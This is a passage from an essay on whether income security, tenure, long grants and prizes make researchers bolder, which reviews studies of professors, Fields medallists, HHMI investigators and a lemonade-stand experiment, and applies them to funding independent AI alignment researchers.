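Boldness may not be the whole explanation. Abramitzky and colleagues found that a father's occupation predicts which discipline a professor chooses, so background also affects what people want to study. Someone who grew up among miners or farmhands may notice questions that colleagues have never thought about, and can introduce a new concept without taking much risk. The wider spread of publication records is harder to explain this way, but it could also come from unequal access to good jobs and collaborators, which would leave some able people with nothing published.

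The selection continues after the doctorate. *The Class Gap in Career Progression* (Stansbury and Rodriguez, 2026) studies the careers of American academics by social background. According to a summary published by the Stone Center (2026), a research centre on inequality in New York, first-generation college graduates are 10% less likely than classmates from the same doctoral programme to have tenure eventually at a highly research-intensive university. Any comparison of established professors leaves out many of the people who had the least to fall back on.

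Independent alignment research may select people in a similar way, since it is easier to live from one short grant to the next with savings or help from parents. A secure income would let in people who have neither, which could make the field's work more original even if no individual researcher behaved differently. But the newcomers might not resemble the scholars from poorer homes who succeeded without such help. If a guaranteed income raised the entry rate of both bold and cautious graduates from poorer homes to 20%, the number of bold academics from those homes would rise from 30 to 60, but their share of all academics from those homes would fall from 68% to 30%.

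## Research before and after tenure

Scholars from poorer homes differ from their colleagues in many ways, so their records cannot show how security affects any one person. Tenure allows a closer comparison because it makes a professor's job permanent at a known date, with years of published work before and after. From then on, the professor can be dismissed only for serious cause. *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep, 2018) notes that a 1940 statement of principles names economic security as one purpose of American tenure. The statement justifies that security as a way to attract able people to the profession, not as a way to encourage bolder research.

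Tripodi and colleagues describe three roles that tenure may play. Universities may use the years before the decision to find people who would work hard anyway, in which case output should stay high afterwards. The prospect of a permanent post may motivate people to publish, in which case output should drop once they have it. Or security may free professors to search for new ideas, which should lead to more unusual work and more failures. Tenure could play all three roles at once, but only the freedom to search would support the case for a secure income.

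### Fifteen disciplines

Tripodi and colleagues followed 12,611 American professors in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, and counted their papers from five years before tenure to five years after. They dated tenure by promotion from assistant to associate professor, although not every university awards the two together, as Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025) acknowledges.

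Publication rates rose steeply, peaked in the year before tenure and then, on average, stayed close to the peak. Output stayed high in ten disciplines that mostly rely on laboratories or large teams, such as biology and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Tripodi suggested in Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work* that teams and continuing grants keep a laboratory productive whatever its head does. Independent researchers who work on alignment theory have no laboratory, so they would probably respond to a secure income more as mathematicians respond to tenure.

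Hardly anyone stopped publishing, and many professors more than doubled their earlier rate. Differences between colleagues shrank until the year before tenure, then widened again after it. One would expect this if people aim for a common standard and diverge once they have met it.

After tenure, professors published fewer hits (papers among the most-cited 5%), and hits made up a smaller share of their papers, while the share that counted as novel grew. Tripodi and colleagues also compared the timing of each professor's most-cited and most novel papers with what they would expect by chance, by randomly shuffling the order of the professor's papers. The most-cited paper came before tenure more often than expected, and the most novel paper came after tenure more often than expected.

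The rise in novelty is small. In an analysis that compares professors with their own earlier selves and adjusts for differences between subfields, a paper published after tenure was 1.6 percentage points more likely to count as novel. Adjusting for differences between journals instead gives a gap of 0.7 points. The professors averaged about 32 papers each over the eleven years. Someone who published 16 of them after tenure would have produced a quarter of an extra novel paper, or a ninth on the lower estimate. The difference is statistically clear across more than 400,000 papers but too small to notice in a single career.

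In the five years after tenure, about two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic and a third dropped an old one, while nearly all kept at least one. These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison, because most researchers followed for eleven years will start something new in the second half. The stronger evidence of a shift is that professors in every discipline published less often on their old topics. In the laboratory fields, papers on new topics made up the difference, so total output did not fall.

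### Tenure or age

Researchers' output tends to rise and then fall over a career, so a peak around tenure could be an effect of age. To test this, Tripodi and colleagues grouped professors by how long they had taken to get tenure, from 6 to 14 years after the doctorate. In each group, output stopped rising around the time of tenure. If age alone explained the peak, it would have come at about the same number of years after the doctorate in every group.

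They also compared the professors with people who never faced the same decision. One comparison matched about 1,500 of the professors with people who completed doctorates in the same year and subfield but did not get tenure during the period. Other comparisons used American-trained researchers who had moved to Britain, Germany or France, researchers in American government agencies, and university employees whose jobs could not lead to tenure. Output in these groups changed smoothly.

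The timing of tenure is not random, however. Departments promote people when their work is going well, and people with a good record can apply early or move to a university that will promote them. If professors' output varied only by luck, and departments promoted each of them after a good year, output would peak around tenure and then fall even though tenure had changed nobody's behaviour. Hits would also become rarer after tenure, because a recent hit helps a candidate win promotion. Only assigning tenure at random, or an accident that had the same effect, could rule out this explanation, and Tripodi and colleagues say such a test is difficult to arrange.

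The evidence that tenure affects novelty is weaker still. The comparisons by years since the doctorate and with other kinds of researcher concern the number of papers, not their novelty. Novelty rises gradually with no obvious break at tenure, as it would if people simply read more widely as they get older. Tripodi and colleagues ranked each paper against others from the same year and subfield to check that the trend is not just a general change in how scientists cite. Tripodi told Physics World that the results show that tenure "allows scientists to take more risks", but a correlation cannot establish that.

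Exhaustion may also explain a dip after tenure. In UW–Madison's *Do academics publish less after getting tenured?*, the sociologist Jessica Calarco says that many researchers feel completely burnt out by the time they get tenure. If so, part of the fall in hit papers comes from the effort of earning tenure, and people who never sought it would not show that part of the fall.

### Economists with fewer hits and more flops

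Brogaard and colleagues asked more directly whether tenure makes people bolder. They traced the careers of everyone who had worked in a leading American economics or finance department between 1996 and 2014, and identified 2,092 people with tenure. The main analysis covers the 980 whose publications in 51 journals they could follow from five years before tenure to ten years after. A paper with two authors counts as half a paper for each. Hits are the most-cited 10% of papers from each year, and flops (which they call "bombs") are the least-cited 10%.

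| | First two years after tenure | Next eight years |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | −30% | −15% |
| Hits | −30% | −35% |
| Flops | not given | +35% |

Ten years after tenure, these economists were publishing about 40% fewer papers and 55% fewer hits than at their peak. The chance that a paper was a hit had fallen from 20% to 15%. Brogaard and colleagues attribute much of the early drop to the timing of promotion. They put more weight on the later decline, because the papers that earned tenure would have been published by then.

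They conclude that economists take fewer risks after tenure. But people who move to safer projects should have fewer flops as well as fewer hits. Suppose that the citations of a researcher's papers follow a bell curve, on a suitable scale, with 10% hits and 10% flops to begin with. Different changes in behaviour would then have these effects:

| Change in the research | Hits | Flops |
|---|---|---|
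| Safer projects (spread shrinks by 20%) | 5% | 5% |
| Bolder projects (spread grows by 30%) | 16% | 16% |
| Less effort on each paper (average falls by a quarter of a standard deviation) | 6% | 15% |
| Bolder projects on unfamiliar ground (spread grows by 30%, average falls by half a standard deviation) | 9% | 27% |

Fewer hits and more flops could thus come from less effort or from bold projects that mostly turn out badly, and the papers in between help to distinguish the two. In the example, less effort cuts hits by 37% and the next-best group of papers (those between the 75th and 90th percentiles) by 23%. Bold work on unfamiliar ground cuts hits by only 15% but the next-best group by 35%, because a wider spread of outcomes offsets some of the loss in hits. Among the economists, hits fell the most, the next-best papers somewhat less, and so on down to the flops, which increased. This pattern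 is consistent with less effort, though there could also have been a small increase in boldness.

Putting less effort into a paper doesn't necessarily mean being idle. Brogaard and colleagues mention that tenured economists may present new papers at fewer seminars, take on more co-authors or choose easier topics. They may also have committees to run, but busy researchers would presumably abandon their least promising papers first, which would make flops rarer. Economists who had started out at ten elite universities showed the same declines of 15% and 35%. So did those with tenure by 1994, whose papers all had at least ten years to collect citations, though an idea that needs twenty years to win acceptance would still look like a failure.

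Brogaard and colleagues also found no sign that tenured economists branched out by working with new co-authors, publishing in new journals or moving into new subject areas. When they compared each economist's work before and after tenure, the chance that a paper was in a new area rose by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly −1 to +3. Their study could easily have missed an increase as small as the one Tripodi and colleagues found in novelty.

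The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found fewer hits after tenure and lower output among economists. Tripodi and colleagues measured novelty and Brogaard and colleagues counted flops, but neither study reported both. A professor who joins several colleagues' projects and gives each a little time might publish papers that combine sources in more unusual ways and receive fewer citations, without making any bold bets. Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*, an article on caution in science, reports a more favorable explanation from Dashun Wang, one of Tripodi's co-authors, that people in solitary fields such as mathematics and economics publish less because they have branched out. The economists' records don't support this, and in Tripodi's data the fields where new topics kept total output up were the laboratory ones.

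### The penalty for changing field

Novel work may also attract fewer citations because its authors have left the field they know. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) call this the pivot penalty. According to Musser, they examined 26 million papers and 1.7 million American patents, and found that just over 7% of papers by researchers working in their home discipline were among the most-cited 5%, compared with 2% of papers by newcomers. The further researchers moved from their home discipline, the worse their papers did. Those who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic faced the same penalty, although the subject was in great demand.

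A newcomer's lack of reputation does not seem to be the main reason scientists lose by moving to a new field, because young scientists, who are unknown even in their own field, lose as much as older ones. Papers by newcomers draw less on the established knowledge of the field they enter, so newcomers may miss what specialists know, and specialists may find the results hard to use.

The penalty is large enough to affect the results of the tenure studies. These figures imply that if professors moved a tenth of their papers from their usual fields to distant ones, their overall hit rate would drop from 7% to 6.5%. About 35% of the economists' papers would have to move to explain the fall of a quarter in their hit rate, and Brogaard and colleagues found no such shift. Tripodi and colleagues even found that professors' papers on new topics after tenure did better than papers that continued their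 old ones. But a topic can be new to a professor without being far from their earlier work. The study's method also assigns no topic to a paper that shares no references with the professor's others, so a single failed paper in a distant field would not count as a new topic.

Some evidence suggests that changing direction helps scientists over a longer period. *Become a better you* (2021) compared scientists' early and late papers, and found that those who had changed direction most had gained most in citations per paper. However, people who fail in a new field may leave research or return to their old field, in which case the scientists with large changes would mainly be those who had succeeded. An anonymous referee, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), objected that the work on the penalty had not sufficiently explored the benefits of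 changing field, and that the timing of rewards might explain some of the result. A move could plausibly harm the next few papers and improve later ones. Three years of income might then cover the period of weaker papers and end before the benefits arrived.

The evidence is less hopeful for people early in their careers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to American doctoral programmes were at a disadvantage if they came from another discipline. Those who got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from somebody who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage at admission. Someone who leaves physics or philosophy to work on alignment may likewise need contact with experienced people in the field, which an income does not provide.

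### Mathematicians who won the Fields Medal

The Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, is awarded every four years to two to four people no older than about 40. It comes with only $15,000 but gives winners lifelong prestige. Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, used the medal to study what successful researchers do when they have little need to prove themselves. They compared 47 medallists with 43 contenders, who had won another major prize and whose early work was highly cited.

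The comparison is fairly good because winning depends partly on chance. The number of medals long depended on how much money was in the fund, and Oded Schramm would almost certainly have won one if he had been born about three weeks later. However, some contenders got onto the list by winning a prize for a lifetime's work, which favours people who stayed productive. Borjas and Doran found much the same result when they excluded the winners of those prizes.

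The medallists and the contenders both published three or four papers a year before the medal. Afterwards, the medallists' output fell by about 24% relative to the contenders'. Before the medal, about 5% of each group's papers were in fields far from those the author was known for. That share later rose to 10% for the contenders and 25% for the medallists.

Papers in a distant field took about 0.2 years longer to prepare. Borjas and Doran estimate that the medal moved around 15% of medallists' papers into such fields, or 0.6 of their four papers a year. The extra preparation would take 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years of work annually, so exploration accounts for about half of the 24% fall in output. The other half may come from leisure, invitations and travel, or less pressure to publish. Supervision doesn't explain the rest, because the medallists also took on slightly fewer students.

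Relative to the contenders, medallists became less likely to have a year of outstandingly cited work (by 15.6 percentage points) and more likely to have a year in which nothing they published was ever cited (by 5.3 points). The economists showed a similar pattern, but the medallists also clearly moved into new subjects. The citation counts came from a limited set of journals, mainly in mathematics, so they would miss much of a medallist's influence on biology or economics. Stephen Smale, for example, proved a famous theorem about shapes in many dimensions and then turned to pendulums and springs, which a young physicist thought an absurd subject for a great mathematician. That work became the mathematical foundation of chaos theory.

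The medallists give the best evidence in this group of studies that a change in someone's position can lead to more exploratory work, but they are not evidence about income. Most of the medallists and contenders presumably had permanent jobs already, and the winners mainly gained a reputation that a failure could hardly damage. The contenders moved into distant fields much less, which fits the earlier prediction that people who fear for their reputation respond little to income alone. One useful similarity is that medallists and conceptual alignment researchers can both begin work on a new question without expensive equipment, a point Borjas and Doran make about mathematics generally.

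### From tenure to a three-year stipend

Tenure has no end date, so a professor can start a ten-year project without worrying about who will pay for the later years. A three-year stipend is more like the period before tenure, when an assistant professor has a salary for a fixed term and then faces a tenure decision. Tripodi told Physics World that the pre-tenure arrangement gives people a strong incentive to publish as much as possible and avoid projects that are likely to fail.

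Some people in insecure positions take risks. The biologist Carl Bergstrom told Musser that he used to advise graduate students to be cautious, until one explained that an academic job was now so unlikely that it made sense to gamble. Independent researchers with little hope of a permanent post may reason the same way, and a stipend that gave them a realistic chance of one could make them more cautious.

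Tenure also follows years of screening. In the large study, 85% of the professors got tenure 6 to 14 years after their doctorate, and by then they had shown that they could finish projects without close supervision. Few of them stopped publishing after tenure, but this is weak evidence about people a funder chooses on a short record, and even weaker evidence about people chosen by lottery. A funder who required an equally long record would exclude most newcomers.

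Finally, tenure brings rank, which has the same advantages as a prestigious award, whereas a stipend provides only income. This may be why, in a survey experiment by Myers and Tham, longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they already had tenure.

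## Long research grants: matched scientists, a survey experiment and a laboratory experiment

A long research grant resembles a guaranteed income for independent researchers more closely than tenure does, because it ends after a fixed number of years. Some funders already expect long grants to make scientists bolder. Myers and Tham mention that when the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) lengthened its awards from five years to seven, it claimed that stable support lets scientists take more risk.

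### Howard Hughes investigators and prize winners

Azoulay and colleagues tested this idea on the 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, when an award still lasted five years. They compared these scientists with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes and had grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI tolerated early failure and left its investigators free to experiment. NIH reviewed its grantees more often, expected them to deliver what they had proposed, and was unforgiving of failure at renewal.

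HHMI had picked exceptional people, so comparing them directly with the prize winners would have been unfair. To make the comparison fairer, Azoulay and colleagues used each scientist's record to estimate how likely HHMI was to appoint them, and gave more weight to the prize winners who looked most like appointees. In a common version of this method, a comparison scientist with probability *p* of being appointed gets the weight *p*/(1 − *p*).

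In an invented example, HHMI appoints half of the scientists with outstanding records, who produce two hits a year, and a tenth of those with good records, who produce one hit every two years. Appointment has no effect on anyone's work. Each comparison scientist with an outstanding record gets a weight of 0.5/0.5 = 1, and each one with a good record gets 0.1/0.9 = 1/9.

| | Appointed by HHMI | Comparison group | Comparison group after weighting |
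|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding record | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Good record | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Average hits a year | 1.25 | 0.65 | 1.25 |

Without the weights, HHMI would seem to have nearly doubled the number of hits, a false effect that the weights remove. Azoulay and colleagues also compared how each group's work changed after the appointment, which removes any fixed difference between the groups that the weights missed.

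By their estimates, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%, and the number of flops by 35%. They counted a paper as a flop if it was cited less, allowing for its age, than the least-cited paper the scientist had published before the appointment. The subject terms attached to HHMI investigators' papers changed more than those attached to the prize winners' papers, which suggests that the investigators had moved on to new topics.

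HHMI may have chosen rising stars who would have done better anyway. Azoulay and colleagues respond that rising stars should have more hits but not more flops, whereas people who place riskier bets should have more of both. This is a reasonable test, but the result is less decisive than it seems because flops rose only about as much as output did (1.35/1.39 = 0.97). A typical paper was therefore no more likely to be a flop, while its chance of being a hit rose by about 41% (1.96/1.39 = 1.41).

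If a tenth of the papers were flops to begin with, and citations follow the bell curve used earlier for the economists, then a rise in average quality large enough to increase the share of hits by 41% would have cut the share of flops to about 8%. It stayed close to 10%. The citation evidence for boldness is therefore a gap of about two percentage points, which could easily come from a busier laboratory giving less attention to its minor papers. The change of topics is better evidence, although a committee that reads research plans may well choose people who are about to change direction.

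The weights cannot correct for promise that does not appear in any publication count. The committee may well have seen such promise, since Nintil found that the HHMI group's record was already far ahead before the award.

Even if the whole effect is real, it comes from HHMI's combined package of money, duration, freedom and prestige. Azoulay and colleagues attribute it to the tolerance of early failure, the reward for long-term success and the freedom. Their comparison cannot show the effect of a secure income because, as Myers and Tham point out, scientists of this standing probably already had tenure or were clearly on the way to it.

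### What professors would do with a longer grant

A better test would lengthen some grants at random without changing anything else. This would be expensive, since the median grant at large American research universities is $300,000 over three years. Existing grants reveal little about the effect of length alone, because long grants are usually large as well. Myers and Tham studied 222,041 grants made to these universities between 2000 and 2012 and found that a grant one year longer was worth about $500,000 more on average. Fewer than 1.5% of the grants lasted more than six years and paid less than $1 million, so very few researchers have received the long, modest support that an income scheme would offer.

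Myers and Tham used imaginary grants instead. Between October 2022 and March 2023 they emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 American universities, and about 3% replied, which left 4,175 professors who did research. Each was asked to imagine an unexpected grant for any research they liked. A computer chose the amount at random, from $100,000 to $2 million, and the length, from two to ten years. The professors then picked the two most important changes that the grant would allow them to make, from a list of five:

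- pursuing riskier projects
- working faster
- pursuing projects less related to their current work
- making ongoing projects larger
- making their work more accurate or reliable

Because grant length was assigned at random, the comparison between two-year and ten-year grants is fair even if professors like to think of themselves as bold. That may well have inflated the share who chose riskier projects (53%), but the bias should be similar for both lengths. The low response rate is a greater concern. To check for bias, Myers and Tham randomly varied the rewards and reminders, which moved the response rate from 1.9% to 4.5%. They found no sign that people who needed more persuading to respond answered differently.

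On average, longer grants had no clear effect on whether professors chose riskier projects, but the effect differed between those with and without tenure. The effects in the table are derived from Myers and Tham's estimates.

| | Would pursue riskier projects with an average grant | Effect of doubling the grant's length |
|---|---|---|
| All professors | 54% | +0.8 points (may be chance) |
| With tenure | 59% | +2.9 points |
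| Without tenure | 47% | −3.6 points |

Longer grants made professors without tenure slightly less interested in risk. Professors on fixed contracts that cannot lead to tenure, about a fifth of the sample, most resemble independent researchers. Their response to a doubling of grant length was about 7 points lower than that of other professors.

These effects are small compared with the 12-point gap between the two groups' interest in risk. A realistic change in a grant, such as making it 15 to 30% longer, moves any of the five choices by only one or two points. Replacing a one-year grant with a three-year guarantee would be a much larger change. By the same estimates, tripling a grant's length, say from two years to six, would raise interest in risk by nearly 5 points among tenured professors and lower it by nearly 6 among the rest.

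Longer grants did make professors of all kinds less concerned with speed. Doubling a grant's length lowered the share who would use the money to work faster by about 4 percentage points. This supports the prediction that a longer horizon favours slow projects, although a slow project can still be a safe bet.

Larger grants, meanwhile, led professors to expand their existing work and made them less likely to take up new directions. One explanation Myers and Tham offer is that a new line of work needs scarce inputs, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills, so a small sum is enough to start it and it is hard to spend much more on it. If HHMI's scientists responded to money in the same way, their large budgets would not explain why they changed topics. Their freedom, the gentle reviews or the way HHMI selected them would be more likely causes.

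### Job security or reputation

Tenure could make longer grants effective for two reasons. The first is job security. Tenure-track professors were on average about two and a half years from a tenure decision, and professors outside the tenure system had contracts of about the same length. A ten-year grant is of little use to someone who may lose their job in the third year. The second is that tenured professors have usually built up a reputation and could lose some of it without serious harm.

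Myers and Tham don't claim to know which reason is right, but one of their analyses slightly favours job security. They used machine-learning methods to search dozens of characteristics for those that best predicted how a professor's interest in risk responded to a longer grant. Tenure predicted the response best, and a second search method also selected it over age, rank or expected fundraising. If reputation were the main factor, one might instead expect older professors, full professors and people who expected to raise a lot of money to respond most. But tenure, age, rank and expected fundraising tend to go together, and such methods often keep one of a group of related characteristics and drop the others. None of the four measures reputation directly, either.

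The evidence on Fields medallists suggests the opposite, because they moved into distant fields after gaining mainly reputation. Both factors may well matter, perhaps at different stages of a career.

Neither reason explains why longer grants would make professors without tenure less willing to take risks. The question's design may be partly responsible, because everyone had to choose exactly two changes. Those who cared less about speed under a longer grant had to pick something else, and professors facing a tenure decision may have preferred to strengthen work they could show to a committee.

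The two explanations have different implications for a funder. If job security was missing, a guaranteed income could provide much of it to independent researchers, including newcomers. If reputation was missing, the same income would embolden only researchers who were already well known, many of whom could find well-paid jobs without help.

The survey is also less discouraging for an income scheme than it first appears, because grants provide only a small part of a typical professor's income. The professors earned about $157,000 a year on average, of which about $25,000 came from grants. A longer grant therefore did not make most of their income more secure. Independent researchers often live on their grants, so a longer grant directly increases their financial security.

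### The price of an extra year

Myers and Tham also asked how much money professors would give up for more time. Each professor saw the size and length of a shorter grant, and then the length of a longer one. They had to say how large the longer grant would have to be for the two to be equally attractive. Myers and Tham assumed that a grant of *A* dollars over *D* years has a value proportional to

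*A*^γ × *D*^(1−γ)

where γ (gamma) shows how much weight the professor puts on money as against time. The answers gave a γ of about 0.77. A grant of $782,000 over three and a half years would then be worth as much as one of $724,500 over four and a half, so the extra year is worth about $57,000. Leaving out the professors most willing to give up money lowers the figure to between $34,000 and $54,000. On the whole, about $50,000 is a fair summary, or 4 to 7% of the grant.

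Professors evidently don't see the length of any one grant as a serious obstacle. Most have a university salary, and many expect to win other grants. The amount they would pay for a longer grant varied as one would expect from this. Myers and Tham used five characteristics, including age and ease of raising money, to predict which professors would value time most. The top fifth by this prediction would pay about $71,000 for another year, and the bottom fifth about $44,000.

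A researcher who lives on a single grant cannot make the same trade. Somebody who needs $40,000 a year to live on gains nothing if a funder stretches $40,000 over two years. The professors' answers are therefore a poor guide to what independent researchers would give up for security. They still support Myers and Tham's wider conclusion that the terms of a grant probably affect who applies more than how the winners work. A long grant with a modest budget would attract people who value time highly and can work cheaply, which describes many conceptual researchers.

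NIH introduced a real trade of this kind in 2015, the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), which gave scientists funding for about 30% longer but reduced the total by 10 to 20%. NIH wanted to let them follow new directions as opportunities arose and to protect laboratories from a sudden loss of support. With a γ of 0.77, the average professor would accept a cut of only about 8% for 30% more time, so it is not surprising that some scientists were happy to exchange money for stability while others worried that they would have to lay people off. Myers and Tham estimate from the survey, not from data on MIRA recipients, that the exchange would change a professor's choice of strategy by about one percentage point.

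### Stable funding and competition in Japan

Japanese professors get some research money automatically from their university (block funding) and compete for the rest with project proposals. Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, used a large survey to find out how each project was funded, then measured the novelty of the resulting papers. On average, papers from projects with competitive funding were more novel than those from projects with block funding alone. The researchers had expected competition to favour conventional work, since panels ask for preliminary results and look at past performance.

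The average advantage of competitive funding again depended on status, holding only for researchers of high standing, such as senior and male researchers. Among junior researchers and women especially, projects that relied on block funding were more novel. Wang and colleagues suggest that reviewers are less open to unusual ideas from people with little standing, which discourages those people from proposing them.

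The American survey, where people without tenure gained nothing from longer grants, may have reached a different result because it looked at a different kind of stability. Its imaginary grants varied in how long the money lasted, and professors could spend any of them on whatever project they liked. Japanese block funding differs from competitive funding mainly in that no panel has to approve the idea. Perhaps junior researchers benefit more from being able to start a project without a committee's approval than from extra years of funding. A funder could offer that freedom even for a single year by choosing people and letting them choose their projects.

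The Japanese comparison is observational, and researchers with both kinds of money choose which projects to pay for with each. A senior professor might use block funding for routine work and write a proposal for the exciting idea, which would make competitive projects look more novel even if competition hadn't encouraged novelty. A junior researcher who expected a panel to reject the exciting idea would do the reverse. Competitive projects may also have had larger budgets. A difference in novelty is only weak evidence about risk.

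### A lemonade stand in the laboratory

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) describes an experiment in a computer laboratory at Harvard Business School that varied participants' pay and observed whether they explored. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round they chose a location, a price, a colour, and the amounts of sugar and lemon, from more than six million possible combinations, and then saw their profit and some customer feedback.

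Every player started with a letter from the previous manager, who had done well selling sour, expensive, green lemonade in the business district and had never tried another location. A player could make small improvements to this recipe (exploitation) or move elsewhere and start again. The best location was the school, where customers wanted sweet, cheap, pink lemonade. Players who moved there without changing the recipe did worse at first, so the better strategy was hard to find through small changes.

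Ederer and Manso randomly assigned players to different pay schemes. Under fixed pay, players earned 50 francs a round (a laboratory currency, 100 to the dollar). Under pay for results, they kept half of all their profits. Under pay for late results, they kept half of the profits from the last ten rounds and nothing from the first ten, so early failures did not reduce their pay. Two more groups had this same scheme but were dismissed after ten rounds if their profits were below 800 francs, a target they could reach with the old recipe. In one of these groups, dismissed players received 250 francs in severance.

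| Pay scheme | Players | Share of first ten rounds spent away from the business district | Share who ended at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Pay for results | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Pay for late results | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| Late results, with dismissal | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| Late results, with dismissal and severance | 78 | 59% | 65% |

(The last column leaves out dismissed players.)

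Pay for late results worked best, as Manso's model predicts. Fixed pay came second, but its advantage over pay for results is uncertain. The difference in exploration could easily be due to chance, and the difference in how many participants found the school falls just short of statistical significance at the usual level.

Players on fixed pay seem to have done worse because they made less effort. They spent an average of 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 under the other two schemes. Only 55% carefully recorded what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid for late results. They also kept varying their recipes in the second half, when it would have been better to settle on the best one found so far. But some fixed-pay players recorded everything and others nothing, and 65% of the more careful ones ended at the school, compared with 47% of the others. This gap may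 be due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that a flat income works better for people who would make the effort anyway, which probably includes most of those who gave up a better salary to study alignment.

Ederer and Manso also used a separate set of gambles to measure how much each player disliked risk. When players were paid for results, the more cautious half explored less and were less likely to find the school, but under fixed pay caution made no consistent difference. This is what we would expect if fear of losing income keeps cautious people from exploring, though cautious players may also differ from the others in other ways that affect how they play.

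The incentive itself seems to have made most of the difference, although the pay scheme could also have given players a hint, since somebody who earns nothing for ten rounds might guess that the designers want them to experiment. To rule this out, Ederer and Manso showed 70 other people both pay for results and pay for late results, and let each roll a die to decide which they would get. Of those who got pay for late results, 69% ended at the school, compared with 39% of the others.

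Ederer and Manso ran a second experiment, at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose results were much less favourable to fixed pay. Thirty people chose whether to look for gold on a familiar mountain, which paid out half the time, look on an unknown one, or stay at home. Looking for gold cost them a little of their earnings. When the unknown mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 of the 30 tried it first under pay for late results and 9 under pay for results. On fixed pay only 3 did, and 25 stayed at home. Money was the only reason to look for gold, because the task had no puzzle to enjoy and benefited nobody else. The lemonade game was somewhat interesting in itself, and research is much more so.

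Paying only for late results can also fail. When the unknown mountain had only a 5% chance of being rich, 17 people stayed at home in the first round, because exploring wasn't worthwhile and ordinary work earned nothing. A funder who rewards only late results needs to be fairly sure that the field contains something worth exploring.

### Dismissal with and without severance

The comparison between the two groups that faced dismissal comes closer than any other evidence to isolating the effect of income security. Both groups played the same game for the same rewards under the same rule, and differed only in what they would receive if they failed. The threat of dismissal cut the time spent exploring in the first half from 82% to 47%. Severance raised it to 59%, reversing about a third of the drop. The difference between 47% and 59% is barely statistically significant.

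It is much less certain whether severance led to more discoveries. Among players who survived the first half, 65% of those with severance and 45% of those without it ended at the school. But Ederer and Manso had to leave out the players who had been dismissed, 27% of those with severance and 18% of those without it, so the survivors in the two groups may not be comparable. Among all players who started, roughly 37 of 78 with severance (47%) survived and ended at the school, compared with 26 of 71 without it (37%). When Ederer and Manso made a similar check using every player's location at the end of the first half, the advantage of severance was no longer significant.

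Players with severance were dismissed more often, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Ederer and Manso take it as a sign that these players explored more and so failed more often. Some of them may instead have cared less about reaching the target, since missing it now paid something and let them leave early.

The severance payment was also modest. Under pay for late results without dismissal, the average final-round profit was 140 francs. A player who made that profit in each of the last ten rounds would earn 700 francs, so severance replaced about 36% of what a dismissed player lost. The $40,000 floor in the earlier example replaces two-thirds of a researcher's $60,000. More generous severance might restore more of the exploration, or it might tempt more people to stop trying.

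Severance also differs from an unconditional stipend in that only people who fail receive it. With severance, a player could earn 700 francs by surviving and 250 by failing. If everyone got the 250 francs, the player could earn 950 or 250, and so would have more to lose. With the logarithmic utility used earlier, the loss from failing is ln(700/250) = 1.03 with severance and ln(950/250) = 1.34 with the stipend. Topping up researchers' earnings to a guaranteed level should therefore reduce the fear of failure at a lower cost than paying everyone the same amount, but it gives them less reason to look for other income.

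The stakes in the laboratory were tiny, with $2.50 in severance, a session of about an hour, and no risk to anyone's home or reputation. The design also ensured that exploring would be rewarded, since a better location existed and the previous manager's letter hinted that other places might need a different approach. A researcher with an unusual idea, however, may explore for three years and find nothing. The experiment can show that protection from failure changes how people search when there is something to find, but not how large the change would be for someone with rent to pay and a problem that may have no solution.

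Another team has begun to repeat the lemonade experiment. Huang (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered a plan to test at least 379 people in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts, with the same game and the original group sizes. The study was still under way when the team last updated the registration, in March 2026. Only the Shanghai sample includes the dismissal and severance groups, with 71 and 78 players. With groups that small, the study would have a good chance of detecting an effect of severance on finding the school only if the true difference were at least about 23 percentage points. The original difference among all players was about 10 points, and detecting that reliably would require nearly 400 players in each group. Another uncertain result would therefore be weak evidence about whether severance works.

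## How independent alignment researchers are paid, and what they report

For most of the past decade, independent alignment researchers could apply for living expenses to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund for work on risks to humanity's future. According to EA Funds, the grant-making programme that housed it, the LTFF made more than 820 grants from 2017 until it closed in 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. Some of the money went to other causes, such as preventing pandemics.

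### One fund closes and others open

The fund's outgoing head gave several reasons for the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The managers had other valuable work to do, and AI safety had many more funders than in 2017. Grants to individuals had also caused legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for the fund, and over time these complications influenced which grants the head was willing to consider. A researcher without an employer can therefore be difficult to fund for reasons unrelated to the research.

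The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time manager and started with about $1 million, enough to pay five people $60,000 a year for three years. Individuals can apply at any time, but EA Funds wants to help people start organisations, which it believes the field lacks most. Most grants will be below $150,000. EA Funds expects the majority to achieve little and hopes that an occasional great success will make up for the rest. However, Manso's model requires a funder to promise another grant to the person who failed, not only to accept failures across its portfolio.

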